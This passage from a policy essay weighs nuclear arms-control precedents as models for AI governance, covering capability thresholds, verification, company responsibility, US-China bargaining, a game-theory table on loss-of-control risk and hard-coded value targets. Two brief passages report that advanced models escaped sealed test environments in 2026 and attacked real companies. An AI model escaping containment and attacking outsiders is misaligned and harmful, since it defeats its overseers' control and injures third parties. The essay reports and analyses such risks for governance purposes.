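Under one proposal, governments would measure models' capabilities and apply stricter rules to any model that could do an agreed dangerous task, such as breaking into a well-defended network without human help. The leaders who signed the Finnish-led call in September 2026 had such thresholds in mind. Hatz describes two ideas that would help put these thresholds into practice. Scharre and Lamberth would limit only specific, well-defined military capabilities, and Wasil and colleagues would make developers show that certain risks stay below a level fixed in advance.

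These thresholds suit AI better than a single measure of computing, but they are harder to check than limits on uranium enrichment. If a model fails a task with the testers' tools and instructions, someone else might later get it to succeed with better tools or further training. Testing also can't begin until the model exists, and by then someone may already have copied it. A rival government might not be able to tell that a developer had crossed a threshold.

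Governments could also ban a particular use of AI, for example by agreeing that it must not make the decision to launch nuclear weapons. That would still leave AI in sensors and intelligence systems, where it could give leaders false confidence in the information behind a launch decision, according to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. Each side would also find it hard to see how the other makes its launch decisions. Lin (2025) considers international limits on AI in nuclear weapons unlikely because checking them would be daunting "even with highly intrusive inspections".

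According to Hatz's review, Hickey argues from the 1987 American–Soviet missile treaty that developers should find technical ways to distinguish permitted AI systems from restricted ones. This could work for equipment built into a weapon, but it seems much less promising for a general model that uses the same weights for many jobs.

### Private companies and two governments

Governments controlled nuclear weapons from the start. American companies built much of the arsenal as government contractors and could not sell bombs to anyone else. In *We Don’t Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, Daalder finds it absurd that private companies can develop, with almost no regulation, a technology their own executives compare to weapons material.

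Company heads also make decisions that have no nuclear equivalent. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* compares them with the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. Releasing a model does not directly kill anyone, but it may give millions of people a tool that some will misuse. According to Hatz, Klyman and Piliero's *AI and the A-bomb* (2024) criticises the nuclear comparison partly because of the role that companies and other non-state actors play in developing AI.

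Some precedents do cover private companies, however. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space, much as seabed law does for governments that sponsor mining companies. An AI treaty could likewise make each government responsible for the developers in its territory.

Seabed mining also shows how a company might get around this. The Metals Company turned to the United States when the international rules took too long. An AI developer might similarly look for the most permissive government, although moving a data centre the size of a power station would be slow and expensive.

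LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue that governing AI at home is more urgent than pursuing international frameworks. This is sensible, since a government that has no rules for its own developers has little to offer in a treaty. But it can work on both at once, and companies are likely to resist domestic limits if they think foreign rivals will face none.

The small number of leading countries is more encouraging. The test ban and the ABM Treaty were possible partly because two governments had most of the relevant weapons and could bargain directly. The United States and China could also bargain directly over the most capable AI models. Their agreement would weaken as companies elsewhere caught up. The test ban had a similar limit, since France and China never signed it and tested in the atmosphere after it took effect.

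### Would fear of losing control be enough?

Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both saw an advantage in limiting the number of nuclear states. They do not expect a similar agreement on AI until the major powers share an idea of what stability would look like.

Fear of losing control of AI is in one way a stronger reason to cooperate than fear of war. A government might hope to survive a nuclear arms race by building more weapons than its rival, but building more AI than its rival would not protect it if its own AI escaped control, since it would suffer along with everyone else.

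But both governments have to believe this could happen, and each has to know what the other is doing. Kluth's *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* describes the problem as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side would do better if both cooperated, but each fears that the other will cheat. Some made-up numbers show how much fear it would take to change this.

Suppose two governments each get 50 if both hold back. If one races alone, it gets 100 and its rival gets 10. If both race, each has an even chance of finishing first and so expects 55. Any race may end in loss of control, which leaves both with nothing.

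| Risk of losing control in a race | If the rival holds back | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Hold back: 50; race: 90 | Hold back: 9; race: about 50 |
| 60% | Hold back: 50; race: 40 | Hold back: 4; race: 22 |

At a 10 percent risk, each government does better by racing, whatever the other does. Once the risk passes 50 percent, each prefers to hold back if the other does too, though even at 60 percent neither wants to hold back alone. Strong fear could therefore make an agreement possible, but the two governments would still need a way to check on each other.

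Kluth thinks a game of Chicken may describe the AI race better. In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each would rather swerve than crash. AI would fit this game if a second racer made disaster much more likely, because a government might then hold back even while its rival raced ahead. Each government would also have a reason to look reckless, in the hope that the other would hold back.

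The events of 2026 offer evidence both for and against the comparison. In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on the industry to "pace the frontier", which Kluth explains as slowing down voluntarily so that regulators can catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, according to the Indian news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI are direct competitors, so this agreement is better evidence of shared fear than another open letter would be.

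President Trump, on the other hand, has said that "whoever wins AI wins". Kluth thinks Trump sees no reason to slow down while the United States is slightly ahead, and that China feels unable to slow down while it is slightly behind. Even so, the two governments agreed that month to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The agreement is closer to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 than to the test ban of the same year, because a hotline can help in a crisis but didn't require either side to give anything up.

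Fear might also lead to attacks. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict that governments would sabotage a rival's data centres, or even bomb them, to stop it from building superintelligence alone. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines the support for each claim in their argument. Attacks on large data centres could make compute monitoring less useful. After Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, Iraq turned to uranium enrichment, which was easier to hide. AI developers could likewise move to smaller, hidden sites.

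### A promise built into the system

A treaty clause works only while governments keep obeying it. When Reagan wanted space-based missile defences, his officials reinterpreted the ABM Treaty. Companies can also change their commitments, as OpenAI did when it removed the cap on its investors' returns. A value target that included everyone would differ from anything in the Cold War regimes, because the AI system would pursue it without anyone having to renew a commitment to it.

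Nobody yet knows how to build such a system reliably. Daalder writes that in summer 2026 Anthropic found that its most advanced models had three times left a sealed test environment and attacked real companies. A developer that cannot always contain its models during testing is probably a long way from making one serve the considered wishes of all humanity.

Rivals would also want proof that the developer had used the agreed target. Inspectors might be able to watch the training and then confirm that the model in use was the one they had seen, by comparing digital fingerprints of the two files. Changing any of the weights would change the fingerprint. It would be harder to tell whether the training had worked, because people can't read from a model's weights what it would do in untested situations.

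Making an AI's target permanent would hold its designers to their promises, but it would also prevent anyone from correcting their mistakes. Governments needed to make corrections to the 1982 seabed rules. By 1994 they had learned that several of the rules were driving away countries whose participation they needed, so they changed those rules. But if an AI's owners could change its target, everyone else would have to trust the owners again.

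### The critics of the nuclear analogy, and the replies

Horowitz and Kahn call the nuclear control system "essentially an export cartel", which works only while its members control something that others cannot get elsewhere. They see no such thing in AI, so they think pursuing an AI agency modelled on the atomic one takes time away from more practical rules for particular industries.

According to a September 2026 essay in Foreign Affairs, the nuclear system was never as successful as its admirers suggest. A Russian version, Minval Politika's *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ*, lists many reasons other than the system why countries did not get the bomb. The cost deterred Sweden and Switzerland, Argentina and Brazil changed course after becoming democracies, and Israeli air strikes destroyed the Iraqi and Syrian programmes. The system did not stop India, Israel, North Korea and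 Pakistan, which were determined to build a bomb.

The essay also attributes the absence of nuclear war partly to luck. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a Soviet submarine came close to using a nuclear torpedo against American ships. An American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and the fighters sent to escort it carried nuclear weapons. According to a Romanian account, Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, the essay also argues that AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima to turn fear into political action. The models that escaped from tests in 2026 caused alarm in Washington but no large-scale harm.

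Röhrlich, however, considers it too simple to say that Hiroshima persuaded world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Several people who shaped early nuclear policy thought they could not stop the spread, and the IAEA was founded more than a decade after the war. A disaster might therefore make an AI agreement more likely without producing one quickly.

Defenders of the analogy rarely claim that nuclear institutions would work unchanged. Allison (2024), in *National Insecurity of AI*, recommends nuclear history because it is the most recent case of people trying to manage a technology that could kill millions. A paper on international security published by OpenAI suggests that the early Cold War may be the closest parallel, but concedes that those years involved "harrowing close calls" and a lot of luck. Daalder goes further, calling on governments to start controlling AI now, the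 way they control nuclear technology.

The critics have the better case on methods, since much of the IAEA's work depends on material it can weigh. The defenders are more persuasive about strategy, because a government deciding whether to trust a rival's promise about AI faces many of the questions that American and Soviet officials faced, even if the promise concerns a computer file rather than nuclear material.

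Neither side gives enough weight to another difference, which is how many governments and companies want the technology. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* says that about two dozen countries have kept some ability to build a nuclear bomb as a hedge, but only nine have one. Most countries that could have built a bomb decided they were better off without it, so nuclear controls had to stop only the few that disagreed. By contrast, almost every government and large company wants more capable AI. AI controls would have a comparable advantage only if most of these governments and companies came to believe that the most dangerous systems would harm their owners too.

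### The comparison feature by feature

| Feature | Result | Precedent it helps or hurts | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Fails | Hurts Antarctica, space and the seabed; Atoms for Peace is closer | AI is a technology, and companies already own it |
| Timing | Mostly fails | Hurts the Antarctic mining ban; the krill dispute is closer | Frontier AI already earns large revenues |
| Finding large data centres | Holds | Helps the ABM Treaty | Satellites can see them, though not what they compute |
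| Counting chips | Partly holds | Helps controls on nuclear fuel | Few companies make the best chips, but smugglers can move them |
| Tracking model weights | Fails | Hurts IAEA safeguards | Anyone with the file can copy it |
| Civil–military line | Fails so far | Hurts the Non-Proliferation Treaty | No agreed measure matches enrichment, and capability tests can miss things |
| Private companies | Partly holds | Helps Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty and seabed sponsorship | Governments can answer for companies, but companies can look for easier rules |
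| Two leading states | Holds for now | Helps the test ban and the ABM Treaty | Two governments could bargain directly until others catch up |
| Shared fear | Unknown | Could help the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a model | Some company leaders want to slow down, but neither government has accepted a limit |
| A promise the system carries out itself | Unknown | No precedent | Nobody has shown how to build it or prove it to a rival |
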